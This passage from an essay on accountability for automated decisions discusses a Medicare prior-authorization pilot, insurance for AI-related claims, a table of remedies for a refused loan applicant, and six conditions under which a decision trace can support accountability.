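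The first outcome study of WISeR has the same weakness. According to the summary in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states over six months and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in untargeted services. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* acknowledges that the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Determining that would require the individual case files and probably later health records.

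Insurance spreads the cost of errors and ensures there is money for compensation. An insurer may also demand tests and logs before it covers the bank, or charge more if the bank has none. However, the insurer may refuse to cover the risk. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from business policies. A bank with full cover might also take less care, unless its premiums rise after mistakes.

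| Approach | What it could give the refused applicant | What it couldn't give |
|---|---|---|
| A trace with a right of appeal | The reasons, a corrected mistake and perhaps the loan | A better result if the reviewer has no power to change the decision |
| Strict liability, if the law covered lending | Compensation without proof of carelessness | The loan, or an explanation of the refusal |
| Outcome audits | Fairer treatment for similar applicants in future | A finding about this application |
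| Insurance | A bank that can afford to pay compensation | A right to receive it |

Liability and audits could put more pressure on the bank than one applicant's complaint, because they can make a bad system expensive. But this applicant could learn only through the trace and appeal that the credit bureau had attached a stranger's debt to the file. An applicant who wanted the loan would probably choose the appeal, while a regulator with thousands of lenders to supervise might get more from audits.

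### What a trace needs to support accountability

A trace can support accountability if it meets these conditions:

1. **It dates from the decision.** The bank creates the record when it uses the system, can't change it secretly, and keeps it until the applicant's last chance to complain has passed.
2. **It covers the organisation's choices.** It includes who approved the system, how the bank pays the vendor and how much time officers have, as well as what the officer clicked.
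3. **It includes the standard for judging the decision.** Robodebt's formula was clear, but a reader could see that it was unlawful only by comparing it with the rule that benefits depend on fortnightly income. For the loan, the standard would include the bank's lending policy and the law on discrimination.
4. **Someone the bank didn't choose can test it.** That person needs the original model or a reliable way to run it, and the freedom to decide which tests to carry out.
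5. **It arrives while it can still help.** An applicant who is buying a house may lose it within weeks, so reasons that arrive after a long lawsuit are little use to them.
6. **It reaches a forum that can act on it.** The forum must be able to correct this refusal. If the same fault affected other applicants, it must also be able to make the bank find them and reconsider their applications, even if they never complained.
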